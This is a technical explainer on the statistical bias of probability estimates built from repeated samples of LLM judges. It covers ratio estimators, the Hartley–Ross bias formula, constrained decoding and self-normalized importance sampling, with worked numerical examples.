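# How Biased Probability Estimates from Sampled AI Judges Affect Calibration and Reward Optimization

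## What is a judge's verdict probability, and how is it estimated?

An AI judge, called a large language model (LLM) judge in the research literature, is a language model that reads a response, usually another model's, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, pick among candidate answers and supply the reward when training a model. Because a judge produces its output by random sampling, it can accept a response on one call and reject the same response on the next. Many developers therefore call it several times and turn the results into a probability. Some ways of doing this are biased, meaning that their estimates differ on average from the quantity they should estimate. This bias can worsen calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and change which responses a training process rewards.

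*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name and described judges that compare two answers, judges that grade a single answer, and judges that grade with a reference solution. The mathematics is simplest for a single response and a yes-or-no verdict. Comparisons without ties can be treated the same way by counting "the first answer is better" as a yes.

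### From reasoning trace to verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Most current judges first write a reasoning trace, a passage that works through the response, and then give the verdict. Each token drawn affects the probabilities of later tokens, so two calls to the same judge can produce traces that differ from the first line, and the judge may find an error in one that it misses in the other. The verdict therefore depends on both which trace is drawn and which verdict token is drawn after it.

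Let r stand for a trace. Write a(r) for the probability that the next token after r is "yes" and b(r) for the probability that it is "no". Their sum, a(r) + b(r), is the valid mass. Whatever is left over sits on tokens that no parser would accept as a verdict. Write E for the average over all the traces the judge might produce, each counted as often as the judge produces it. The valid-verdict rate is then v = E[a + b], and the verdict probability is

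θ = E[a] / E[a + b].

In words, θ is the chance that the judge accepts the response, given that the call ends in a usable verdict.

The consistency of a judge's verdicts across repeated calls varies greatly from item to item. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers fifty times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6 percent of trials differed from the most common verdict for the pair. The figure reached 56 percent on one reasoning task (ties were allowed, so the most common verdict could hold less than half the trials), while about three in ten pairs received the same verdict every time. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of this variation may come from position rather than sampling.

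Verdicts flip less often at temperature zero, but Yagubyan still measured flip rates of 2.8 and 7.9 percent. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical requests to four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that between 0.13 and about 10 percent of pairs of runs disagreed, depending on the judge and benchmark. Ayyagari suspects numerical effects from the way cloud servers batch requests, but did not isolate a cause. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes earlier retest studies, in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1. If verdicts are independent and each is yes with probability θ, two runs disagree with probability 2θ(1 − θ), which is about 10 percent at θ = 0.95 and 50 percent at θ = 0.5.

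Some calls also return no usable verdict, and how often this happens depends heavily on the set-up. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, prompted four off-the-shelf reasoning models to check mathematical solutions and got unusable output in 8 to 55 percent of cases, because the models looped, ran out of tokens, or started solving the problem themselves. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24 percent of a judge's verdicts did not parse, mostly because the text hit the length limit before the verdict. Once Ayyagari forced the output into a fixed schema, at least 99.8 percent were valid. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, read token probabilities at a forced yes-or-no position, and the valid tokens had too little probability in only 0.03 percent of judgments. So v, the share of calls that return a usable verdict, can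 be anywhere from below one half to almost one.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The verdict probability θ is a property of the whole judging procedure, which includes the model, prompt, temperature and length limit. Changing the prompt can change θ even when the response being judged stays the same. θ also depends on how the verdict token is chosen. A judge that samples its trace but always takes the most probable verdict token can have a different θ from one that also samples the verdict.

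A second number is the probability of the final token after one particular trace, a(r) or its normalized form a(r)/(a(r) + b(r)). The trace has usually settled the verdict by that point, so this number is not the judge's overall confidence, though people often read it that way. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect on GPT-4o, which scored responses on a nine-point scale. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the score distribution averaged 0.103 when the model answered directly and 0.039 when it reasoned first. Khalifa and colleagues also found that their scores clustered near 0 or 1. When a judge reasons first, part of its uncertainty is over which trace it will produce, and a single call cannot reveal that part. In an example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues,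 2024), the verifier examined a solution with an algebra error. The printed trace catches the error and ends in "No", but the score averaged over many traces was 0.438, so many of the other traces must have leaned towards "Yes".

Another quantity is the rate at which people would accept the response, which is also often a fraction because people disagree with each other. Human raters were unanimous on 1,132 of the 1,814 comparisons in the MT-Bench data that Wang and colleagues used. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure is an average over many items, so θ may still differ from the human acceptance rate on any one of them.

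A judge's verdict probability is also separate from whether the response is correct, which for a mathematics problem is a yes or a no. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. Under the default prompt, GPT-4 judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it had a reference solution to compare the same answers against, it made this mistake in 3 of 20.

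More sampling brings an estimate closer to θ but does not change how far θ is from human opinion or the truth. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the judges it tested were self-consistent but that each erred in its own direction. Changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved their average severity by no more than 9 points in 1,000. The paper concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", where "biased" refers to the judge's own systematic error. Estimator bias, by contrast, is the gap between the average estimate and the quantity it is meant to approach (the estimand), and it can arise even when the judge has no systematic error.

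### Four ways to compute the estimate

Suppose a judge writes one of two traces, each half the time. In the clean trace, the judge checks the response and finds it sound, which gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. In the muddled trace, the judge's reasoning becomes confused, which gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, with the other half of the probability on tokens that are not a verdict. Then E[a] = 0.5 and v = 0.75, so θ = 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. A developer who samples K traces can estimate θ in any of the following ways.

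| Procedure | Formula | Value for very large K |
|---|---|---|
| Count sampled verdicts | number of yes / (number of yes + number of no) | 0.667 |
| Average the "yes" probability | mean of a(r) | 0.500 |
| Normalize within each trace, then average | mean of a(r)/(a(r) + b(r)) | 0.550 |
| Average first, then divide | mean of a(r) / mean of (a(r) + b(r)) | 0.667 |

Counting verdicts requires only the judge's text. Each valid verdict is a yes with probability θ, so the share of yeses among valid verdicts equals θ on average, provided at least one call was valid. If the developer divides by all K calls instead, failures count as rejections and the estimate drops to 0.5. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared other confidence measures with vote shares and found that ten samples at temperature 0.7 worked best.

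Zhang and colleagues average the "yes" probability. Their generative verifier writes a trace, reads off the probability of the token "Yes", and by default averages over 32 traces. This average estimates E[a], which equals θ times v. Their model was trained to finish every trace with Yes or No, so v is presumably close to one and the estimate is close to θ. For an off-the-shelf judge that fails to give a verdict a quarter of the time, the expected average is only three quarters of θ. The method's advantage over counting verdicts is that it reads the verdict probability directly, which removes one of the two layers of chance.

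When Khalifa and colleagues sample several reasoning traces from their verifier, they normalize the score for each trace before averaging. The verifier writes up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning, then the software appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and computes the score as P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)). *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the same formula, written as a softmax over the two tokens, for generative process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Because the software appends the question even when the reasoning is unfinished, a trace cut off mid-thought still yields a score, which counts equally in the average.

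In the example, normalizing each trace first gives (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 instead of two thirds, because it weights every trace equally, while θ weights each trace in proportion to its valid mass. The two values correspond to different ways of handling an unusable verdict. If a system discards the whole call and starts again with a fresh trace, it will end up accepting the response two thirds of the time. If it keeps the trace and redraws only the last token, it will accept the response 55 percent of the time. Either policy is acceptable, but they define different judges, and a developer should know which one the score describes.

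Averaging first and then dividing gives a ratio estimator, one sample average divided by another. It approaches θ as K grows, but for small K its expected value generally differs from θ by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K. At K = 1 it is the same as normalizing within the trace. None of the systems described here pools token probabilities this way. The closest common practice is dropping unparsed outputs from the denominator, as Ayyagari did when computing flip rates from the runs that parsed.

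Some judges write no trace. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that check a response against one written criterion at a time, and compares three ways of reading the answer. The first lets the model write a verdict and treats output that does not parse as invalid. The second trains a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. The third, forced-choice scoring, takes the log-probabilities of "Yes" (log a) and "No" (log b) at the next position and applies the logistic function σ to their difference. Since σ(log a − log b) = a/(a + b), this is the normalized token score again. A judge with no trace to sample has only one value of a and one of b, so for that judge the last two rows of the table both equal θ exactly.

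### Bias, variance and mean squared error

A coin example can define the remaining terms. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and we estimate that probability by the share of heads in ten tosses. The bias of an estimator is its average over many repetitions minus the estimand, and here it is zero. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4/10 = 0.024, so a typical estimate is off by about 0.15. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the estimand, and it always equals the squared bias plus the variance.

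If a coin's true probability of heads is 0.6, an estimator that ignores the tosses and always returns 0.5 has a bias of −0.1 and no variance. Its mean squared error is therefore 0.01, less than half that of the fraction of heads in ten tosses. With a thousand tosses, the fraction's error falls to 0.00024, while the fixed estimate's stays at 0.01. Adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the ten tosses before computing the fraction gives an intermediate estimator. It averages 0.583 and has a mean squared error of about 0.017, and its bias shrinks as the number of real tosses grows.

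The two-trace judge behaves the same way. When θ is the estimand and the budget is ten calls, normalizing within each trace gives a root-mean-square error of 0.16, slightly better than the 0.18 from counting valid verdicts, despite a bias of −0.117. With a hundred calls, the error from counting falls to 0.05, while the error from normalizing is still 0.12 because the bias remains. If the developer wanted the average forced choice instead, the estimand would be 0.55 and the normalized score would be unbiased.

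### Where the estimate goes

In the simplest uses, a developer publishes the verdict probability as a win rate or a confidence, or uses it to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. These uses require the number to be accurate when taken literally.

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N candidate responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used this method to raise the share of grade-school mathematics problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. Only the order of the scores matters, so an error that shifts all the scores equally doesn't change which response is kept.

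The third use is training, which adjusts the model that writes the responses, called the policy, to raise its expected reward, the average score over the responses it would produce (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Auditor*). Xie and colleagues trained policies with their written-verdict and probe judges using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. They tested forced-choice scores only on fixed sets of responses. During training, the policy keeps shifting towards responses that the estimate scores higher, which may include responses that alter the judge's valid mass.

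## When is a ratio of sample averages biased, and by how much?

This is an old problem in survey statistics. *Math 408, Lecture 18* (Zuev, 2013) gives the example of an agency that samples households to estimate the unemployment rate among men. The natural estimate divides the average number of unemployed men per household by the average number of men per household. The agency does not control how many men its sample contains, so both the numerator and the denominator vary from sample to sample. Pooling a judge's token probabilities has the same form, with a trace corresponding to a household, its valid mass to the number of men, and its "yes" probability to the number of unemployed men.

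Let m = a + b be the valid mass of one trace, so the valid-verdict rate is v = E[m]. For a sample of K traces, let ā and m̄ be the sample averages of a and m. The estimator of θ = E[a]/v is R̂ = ā/m̄. Both sample averages are unbiased, but R̂ is generally biased because the expectation of a ratio need not equal the ratio of the expectations.

The bias can be large when a developer samples few traces. For example, suppose half of a judge's traces are clear, with a = 0.90 and b = 0.10. The other half are muddled, with a = 0.04 and b = 0.16, and the remaining 0.80 of the probability is on tokens that are not a verdict. Then E[a] = 0.47, v = 0.60 and θ = 0.783. With one trace, the estimate is 0.90 or 0.20 with equal chance, so the expected estimate is 0.550. With two traces, the estimate is 0.90 if both are clear (probability 1/4), 0.20 if both are muddled (1/4), and 0.94/1.20 = 0.783 if there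 is one of each (1/2), so the expected estimate is 0.667. With four traces, it is 0.736.

A muddled trace has a fifth of the valid mass of a clear one, so it should have a fifth of the influence, but this happens only when the sample also contains a clear trace. If every sampled trace is muddled, the low mass cancels between the numerator and the denominator, and the muddled traces determine the whole estimate. Larger samples are less likely to contain only muddled traces.

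### From Laplace to an exact formula

People used ratio estimates long before anyone worked out their bias. In *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités*, Laplace estimated the population of France from the number of yearly births. At his request, the government counted the inhabitants of selected communes in thirty departments on 22 September 1802 and found 2,037,615 people. Those communes had averaged about 71,866 births a year over the previous three years, or one for every 28.352845 inhabitants. Laplace multiplied this ratio by a round one million births for the whole country and got 28,352,845 people.

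For a country with 1.5 million births, Laplace also put the odds at about 1,161 to 1 that such an estimate would be off by less than half a million inhabitants. These odds describe the spread of the estimate, and they assume that the inhabitants are independent draws from one urn. But he had chosen communes whose mayors seemed zealous and intelligent enough to supply good figures, so his odds were probably too high.

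In 1897, Karl Pearson warned of "spurious correlation" between ratios that share a denominator. Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates this with sets of three unrelated bone measurements taken at random. If two measurements in each set are divided by the third, the two quotients will show a correlation of perhaps 0.5 over many sets, only because they share a denominator. Later writers sometimes cite Pearson's warning as the first notice of estimator bias, which is a different problem because it affects the average of a single ratio.

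The exact formula for the bias came from Hartley and Ross in 1954, and deriving it takes three lines. Start with the definition of the covariance between the estimate and its own denominator:

Cov(R̂, m̄) = E[R̂ m̄] − E[R̂] E[m̄].

Since R̂ is ā/m̄, the product R̂ m̄ is just ā, whose average is E[a]. The average of m̄ is v. So

Cov(R̂, m̄) = E[a] − v E[R̂],

and dividing by v and rearranging gives

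bias = E[R̂] − θ = −Cov(R̂, m̄)/v.

The only condition is that m̄ is above zero in every sample. If samples with a large total mass also tend to give high estimates, the covariance is positive and the estimator is too low on average. In the example with two traces, the covariance is 0.07, so the bias is −0.07/0.60 = −0.117, which is the difference between 0.667 and 0.783.

*Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) applies the same identity to randomized trials that assign whole clusters of people, such as schools, to a treatment. The average outcome under treatment weights each treated cluster by its size and divides by their total size, which depends on which clusters are randomly assigned to treatment. The bias depends on how much cluster sizes vary and on whether large clusters have different outcomes from small ones. Similarly, a judge's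 pooled score is biased only if its traces differ in valid mass and those with more mass lean differently from those with less.

The direction of the bias depends on which answer the muddled traces favour. The estimate for "no" is b̄/m̄ = 1 − R̂, so its bias has the same size and the opposite sign. If we swap a and b in the example, θ becomes 0.217 and the expected estimate from two traces is 0.333, which is too high. In both versions, a small sample gives the muddled traces too much influence, which moves the expected estimate towards the answer they favour.

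### The first-order formula

The exact formula contains R̂ itself, so using it requires knowing how R̂ varies across samples. Zuev notes that the mean of such a ratio has no general closed form. Statisticians approximate it with the delta method, which replaces a curved function with the first few terms of its Taylor series. Shalabh gives the standard derivation in *Ratio and Product Methods of Estimation*, and it applies to a judge as follows.

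Write the errors of the two sample averages as proportions:

e₁ = (ā − E[a])/E[a] and e₂ = (m̄ − v)/v.

Both average zero. Substituting them into the estimator gives R̂ = θ(1 + e₁)/(1 + e₂). As long as e₂ lies between −1 and 1, the factor 1/(1 + e₂) equals 1 − e₂ + e₂² − e₂³ and so on. Multiplying out and dropping every product of three or more errors leaves

R̂ ≈ θ(1 + e₁ − e₂ − e₁e₂ + e₂²).

Now take averages. The terms e₁ and e₂ vanish. For independent traces, the average of e₂² is Var(m)/(K v²), and the average of e₁e₂ is Cov(a, m)/(K E[a] v). Since θ = E[a]/v, the result simplifies to

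bias ≈ (θ Var(m) − Cov(a, m))/(K v²).

The bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of traces because its formula divides by K. The variance term raises the estimate because underestimating the denominator increases the ratio more than overestimating it by the same amount decreases it. The covariance term lowers the estimate because a high numerator tends to occur with a high denominator, which offsets it. The two terms cancel when Cov(a, m)/Var(m) = θ, which means the regression line of a on m passes through the origin.

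The bias can be very small, as it was in Laplace's population estimate. In his urn model, the number of inhabitants counted is fixed and only the number of births is random, so the covariance is zero and the estimate is slightly too high. With some 72,000 births in the denominator, the formula gives an excess of about 380 people in 28 million, which was too small to matter to him.

In the example, Var(m) = 0.16 and Cov(a, m) = 0.172. The numerator of the formula is therefore 0.783 × 0.16 − 0.172 = −0.0467, and dividing by v² = 0.36 gives a bias of about −0.130/K. That is about −0.032 for a judge with four traces and −0.016 for a judge with eight. The exact values come from listing every possible mix of clear and muddled traces.

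| Traces (K) | Expected estimate | True bias | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | −0.233 | −0.130 |
| 2 | 0.667 | −0.117 | −0.065 |
| 4 | 0.736 | −0.047 | −0.032 |
| 8 | 0.764 | −0.020 | −0.016 |
| 16 | 0.774 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

The formula understates the bias at every sample size here. The true bias is 1.8 times as large with one or two traces and almost 1.5 times as large with four. Both kinds of trace satisfy a = 1.075m − 0.175, so the estimate equals 1.075 − 0.175/m̄, and all of the bias comes from averaging 1/m̄. The two masses, 1.0 and 0.2, are equally likely and equally far from their mean, so the odd powers of e₂ average to zero. The even powers all have positive averages, but the formula keeps only the squared term.

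Adding the next term improves the estimate of the bias, within limits. *CARE* (2025), a paper on medical biomarkers that are ratios, includes terms up to 1/K² in the expansion and subtracts the result from the estimate. It extends *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (2022), which derived the bias to remove it from a measure of calibration error. In the example with two kinds of trace, the extra term is −0.173/K². With four traces, it brings the predicted bias to −0.043, close to the true −0.047. With one trace, the predicted bias is −0.302, which overshoots the true −0.233.

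The first-order formula can also overstate the bias. Suppose one trace in ten is clear and the rest are muddled, so that v = 0.28 and θ = 0.45. For four traces, the formula predicts a bias of −0.115, but the true bias is −0.092. This case also breaks the condition on e₂, which requires m̄ to stay below 2v. If one of the four traces is clear, m̄ is 0.40, but if two are clear, it is 0.60, which is above the limit of 0.56.

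David and Sukhatme (1974), in *On the bias and mean square error of the ratio estimator*, note that the usual derivation assumes this kind of condition for every possible sample, and that it will rarely hold. They justify the approximation without the condition and give bounds on the approximation's error. Judges meet the condition more easily than most surveys do. Valid mass is a probability and cannot exceed one, so the condition holds for any judge with v above one half.

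### A bound that needs no approximation

The exact formula also limits how large the bias can be. A covariance is never larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations. Applying this to Cov(R̂, m̄) and dividing by v gives the Hartley–Ross bound:

|bias| ≤ (standard error of R̂) × (coefficient of variation of m̄).

The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate across repeated samples, and the coefficient of variation is a quantity's standard deviation divided by its mean. With four traces in the example, the standard error is 0.163 and the coefficient of variation is 0.333, so the bound is 0.054. The size of the true bias is 0.047. With one trace, R̂ and m̄ each take only two values and rise and fall together, so the bound exactly equals the size of the bias, 0.233.

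Shalabh uses the bound to derive a rule of thumb that analysts can ignore the bias for most purposes if the coefficient of variation is below 0.1, because the bias is then less than a tenth of the standard error. In the example, the coefficient for m̄ is 0.667/√K with K traces, so the rule requires at least 45 traces. The coefficient also affects how large a sample other large-sample formulas need to be reliable. *Ratio method of estimation in sample surveys* compared the usual approximation for the variance of a ratio with exact results, and found that the approximation needed a larger sample to be accurate when the denominator was more variable.

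A developer who knows only the valid-verdict rate v can still apply the rule. Because m lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most v(1 − v), so the coefficient of variation of m̄ is at most √((1 − v)/(vK)). More than 100(1 − v)/v traces are therefore always enough, which means 34 traces at v = 0.75, 12 at v = 0.90, and 2 at v = 0.99. The bias of a pooled score is negligible beside its sampling noise for a judge that almost always puts its probability on "yes" or "no", whatever the relation between mass and verdict, and is mainly a concern for judges that often fail to reach a verdict.

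The rule compares the bias with the noise in one response's score, but averaging over many responses reduces the noise. Suppose a developer scores 400 responses, all like the one in the example, with four traces each. The standard error of the average is 0.163/20, or about 0.008. The bias is still −0.047, which is nearly six standard errors in size.

Survey statisticians encounter this problem with the separate ratio estimator, which computes a ratio within each stratum (subgroup) and then combines the results. Shalabh shows that with k similar strata, the bias is about k times that of a single ratio computed from the same total sample, because each stratum gets 1/k of the data. The developer could nearly remove the bias by adding up all the "yes" probabilities across the benchmark and dividing once by the total valid mass. But this would give more weight to responses on which the judge more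 often reaches a verdict, so the result would no longer be the plain average of the verdict probabilities.

### Why counting valid verdicts is unbiased

A score with a random denominator can still be unbiased. For example, the most common judge score is the share of yeses among the N valid verdicts. N is random, but the score is exactly right on average as long as the calls are independent and at least one is valid.

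Given N valid verdicts, each is a yes with probability θ, so the expected share of yeses is θ whether N is three or ten. Averaging over N therefore also gives θ, and the covariance between the estimate and its denominator in the exact formula is zero.

The count also satisfies the regression condition. A call with a valid verdict has m = 1 and an expected "yes" count of θ, while a call with an invalid verdict has m = 0 and an expected count of zero. Whenever the expected "yes" value at a given mass is θ times that mass, the argument above applies and the ratio is exactly unbiased at every sample size. This includes graded token probabilities if the average share of the mass on "yes" is the same for traces with low mass as for traces with high mass. A developer who stores both token probabilities for each trace can check this by plotting a/m against m.

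An unbiased count can still be noisy. With four calls to the judge in the example, counting valid verdicts has a root-mean-square error of 0.287. The pooled ratio avoids the randomness of drawing the verdict token, and its error is 0.170, including bias.

The requirement of at least one valid verdict matters for small samples. All K calls fail with probability (1 − v)^K, which for v = 0.60 is 40 percent with one call and 2.6 percent with four. The estimate remains unbiased if the system keeps calling the judge until it has a preset number of valid verdicts, whether one or five. If the system instead records a zero when every call fails, the expected score is θ(1 − (1 − v)^K), which in the example is 0.470 with one call and 0.763 with four.

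Counting becomes biased again when the verdicts are not independent. A developer might try to save money by sampling one long trace and drawing the final token a hundred times. A clear trace would yield a hundred valid verdicts, about 90 of them yeses. A muddled one would yield about 20, about 4 of them yeses. The share of yeses would be close to 0.90 or 0.20, depending on the trace, so the expected score is again 0.550. The hundred draws remove nearly all the noise from the last token, but they still sample only one trace. In Zuev's survey, the equivalent mistake would be to interview every man in one household and treat the answers as a sample of the whole country.

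Weights that depend on the verdict have a similar effect. Suppose a judge accepts a response half the time, reporting a confidence of 0.9 whenever it says yes and 0.5 whenever it says no. Dividing the total confidence of the yeses by the total confidence of all verdicts gives 0.45/0.70 = 0.643 in a very large sample. With one call, the ratio averages 0.500, and with two it averages 0.571, because the denominator depends on the verdicts. The same algebra applies when traces are weighted because they come from a distribution other than the one of interest.

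### Averaging the ratios instead

The remaining procedure normalizes the score within each trace and then averages. Write s = a/m for the share of a trace's valid mass that is on "yes". The average of s over K traces is an unbiased estimate of E[s] for any K. The question is how E[s] relates to θ. Since a = s × m, the average of a is E[s] × v + Cov(s, m), and dividing by v gives

θ = E[s] + Cov(s, m)/v.

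In the example, E[s] is 0.550, the covariance is 0.14, and 0.550 + 0.14/0.60 = 0.783. The equation does not contain K. Averaging the normalized scores of a hundred traces gives a number near 0.55, with a standard error of 0.035, while the pooled ratio from the same traces averages 0.782. Shalabh derives the equivalent result for surveys, where the bias of an average of ratios is minus a population covariance and does not depend on the sample size.

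*Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011) addresses the same choice in secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which an instrument counts ions of different isotopes over many short cycles. An analyst can divide the total counts, or compute a ratio for each cycle and average those. With n cycles, the first-order bias from dividing the totals is n times smaller, because the total in the denominator varies much less, relative to its size, than the count from a single cycle. Analysts usually want to estimate one true isotope ratio for the sample, so the average of the ratios is a worse estimate.

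For a judge, E[s] and θ differ because clear and muddled traces tend toward different verdicts. There is no counting noise within a trace, because the software reads a and b exactly from the model's output. When a call fails, starting again with a new trace corresponds to θ, while keeping the trace and forcing a verdict from it corresponds to E[s].

A developer can switch from one to the other by accident. Many systems guarantee a valid answer by constrained decoding, which blocks all but the permitted tokens and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. If "yes" and "no" are the only tokens allowed at the final position, each muddled trace must produce a verdict, and it produces "yes" with probability 0.04/0.20 = 0.20. The valid-verdict rate rises from 0.60 to 1, which makes the denominator constant and removes the ratio bias. But the probability that the judge accepts the response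 drops from 0.783 to 0.550, even though the model, prompt and response are unchanged.

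## What changes when the judge's samples come from a different distribution?

Constrained decoding changes a judge's last token, but other settings change the traces that come before it. A developer who wants one judge's verdict probability often has traces from a slightly different judge, such as the same model at a lower temperature, a compressed copy, or an earlier version. A plain average of those verdicts estimates θ for the judge that wrote the traces, however many traces it includes. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives extra weight to traces that this judge writes less often than the target judge would. Its usual form is another ratio of sample averages, so it has the same kind of bias.

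Temperature has the most direct effect. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, lowering T to 0.5 changes them to 0.988 and 0.012. Higher temperatures usually make a judge less consistent, but they don't necessarily change how it ranks responses. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 prompt-response pairs five times each at temperatures 0, 0.5 and 1, and the correlation between its mean scores and the responses' known levels stayed near 0.88. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports almost no change in two measures of inconsistency for two Qwen3 models between temperatures 0.1 and 0.9. These figures summarize many items, so θ could still change substantially for a single response.

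The same model parameters can produce different probabilities in different software. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the same parameters in text-generation software and training software, then compared the probabilities for the same tokens. For a dense model, the differences were about the size of rounding error. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, the two programs sometimes used different subnetworks for the same token, which could make the probabilities differ sharply. Compressing a judge changes the parameters themselves, so it may alter the judge's traces more than switching software does.

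### Self-normalized importance sampling

The target is the judge of interest, and the proposal is the judge that wrote the traces. They write trace r with probabilities p(r) and q(r), respectively, and the trace's importance weight is w(r) = p(r)/q(r). For simplicity, we assume that every trace ends in a valid verdict z(r), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The expected value of w(r) × z(r) over the proposal's traces is the sum of q(r) × p(r)/q(r) × z(r), which equals θ. By the same argument, the expected weight is 1.

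Self-normalized importance sampling divides the total weight of the yeses by the total weight of all K traces:

θ̂ = (w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K).

The division cancels any unknown constant in the weights and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. It also makes θ̂ a ratio estimator, with w × z in the role of the "yes" probability and w in the role of the valid mass. The first-order formula for the bias of a ratio then has the numerator

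θ Var(w) − Cov(wz, w) = θ(E[w²] − 1) − (E[w²z] − θ) = −E[w²(z − θ)],

where E is an average over the proposal's traces. Since the mean weight is one, the result is

bias ≈ −E[w²(z − θ)]/K.

The square gives most of the influence to traces with large weights, which the proposal generates too rarely. If those traces mostly reject the response, the expectation is negative and the estimate is too high, while the estimate is too low if they mostly accept it.

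Suppose a response has a subtle error. The target judge generates a careful trace 40 percent of the time, and then it detects the error and rejects the response. Otherwise it generates a quick trace and accepts, so the acceptance probability is θ = 0.6. The proposal uses a lower temperature and generates the careful trace only 10 percent of the time. A careful trace therefore has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a quick one has weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. This gives E[w²(z − θ)] = −0.80 and a bias of about 0.80/K.

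| Traces (K) | Expected estimate | True bias | First-order formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 32 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With one trace, the weight cancels, and the expected estimate is just the proposal's own acceptance rate, 0.9.

The weight has to cover the whole trace. In the example, both judges give the same verdict after the same trace, so weighting only the verdict token would make every weight equal to one and leave the estimate at 0.9 at any sample size. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias in GRPO, which weights each token of a response by its own probability ratio and ignores the ratios of the tokens before it.

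### Bounds on the error

The size of the error depends mainly on how unequal the weights are. A common measure is ρ = E[w²]/E[w]², which is 1 when all weights are equal and 2 in the example. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, proved that for any quantity between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 12ρ/K in size and the mean squared error is at most 4ρ/K. A verdict lies between 0 and 1, so applying the result to 2z − 1 gives tighter limits:

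|bias| ≤ 6ρ/K and mean squared error ≤ ρ/K.

These bounds hold at every sample size if the traces are independent, E[w²] is finite, and the proposal can produce every trace that the target can, but they are loose. With eight traces in the example, the bound on the bias is 1.5, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. With 200 traces, the bound is 0.06, while the true bias is about 0.004.

Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2026) proved in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* that the bias generally shrinks no faster than 1/K, even when the weights have no upper limit. An upper bound alone could not show this. K times the bias approaches −E[w²(z − θ)], so the bias is exactly of order 1/K unless that expectation is zero. For a yes-or-no verdict, this limit holds if some power of w slightly above 2 and some negative power of w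 both have finite averages. The second condition keeps weights from being close to zero too often. Hesterberg published the expression in 1988, but his derivation did not show that the bias was finite.

If a judge has a length limit, it can write only finitely many traces, so its weights have a maximum. But that maximum can be so large that any practical sample is far too small for the 1/K formula to be accurate. The theory for unbounded weights is then a better guide. For instance, when the average of the weights raised to a power is finite only for powers up to 1.5, the same paper's bound on the average absolute error shrinks as K to the power −1/3, so halving the bound takes eight times as many traces.

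The bias also means that a developer who averages over many responses must use part of a fixed budget of judge calls for more traces per response. Deligiannidis and colleagues cite the result that, with a bias of order 1/K and the best split of the budget, the mean squared error of such an average falls as the budget to the power −2/3. Ten times as many judge calls therefore reduce the error by a factor of 4.6, compared with 10 for an unbiased estimator. Some methods reduce the bias itself, including the repeated resampling that Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues proposed in *BR-SNIS* (2022).

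### Effective sample size

When a few traces hold most of the weight, the nominal sample size is misleading. The effective sample size is the number of direct draws from the target that would give the same variance. Practitioners approximate it by

ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

Eight equal weights give an ESS of 8. If one trace has weight 63 and the other seven each have weight 1, the heavy trace has 90 percent of the total weight, and the ESS is 70²/(63² + 7) = 4,900/3,976, or about 1.23. The estimate is then close to the verdict of that one trace. If it rejects the response and the other seven accept it, θ̂ is 0.10.

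In large samples the ESS approaches K/ρ, so in the example with careful and quick traces, eight traces should have an ESS of about four. But 43 percent of samples of eight contain no careful trace. In those samples every weight is 2/3, so the ESS is 8, even though the estimate is 1.00 and θ is 0.60. A high ESS can therefore mean that the sample has missed the traces that matter most, although a low ESS is still a reliable warning.

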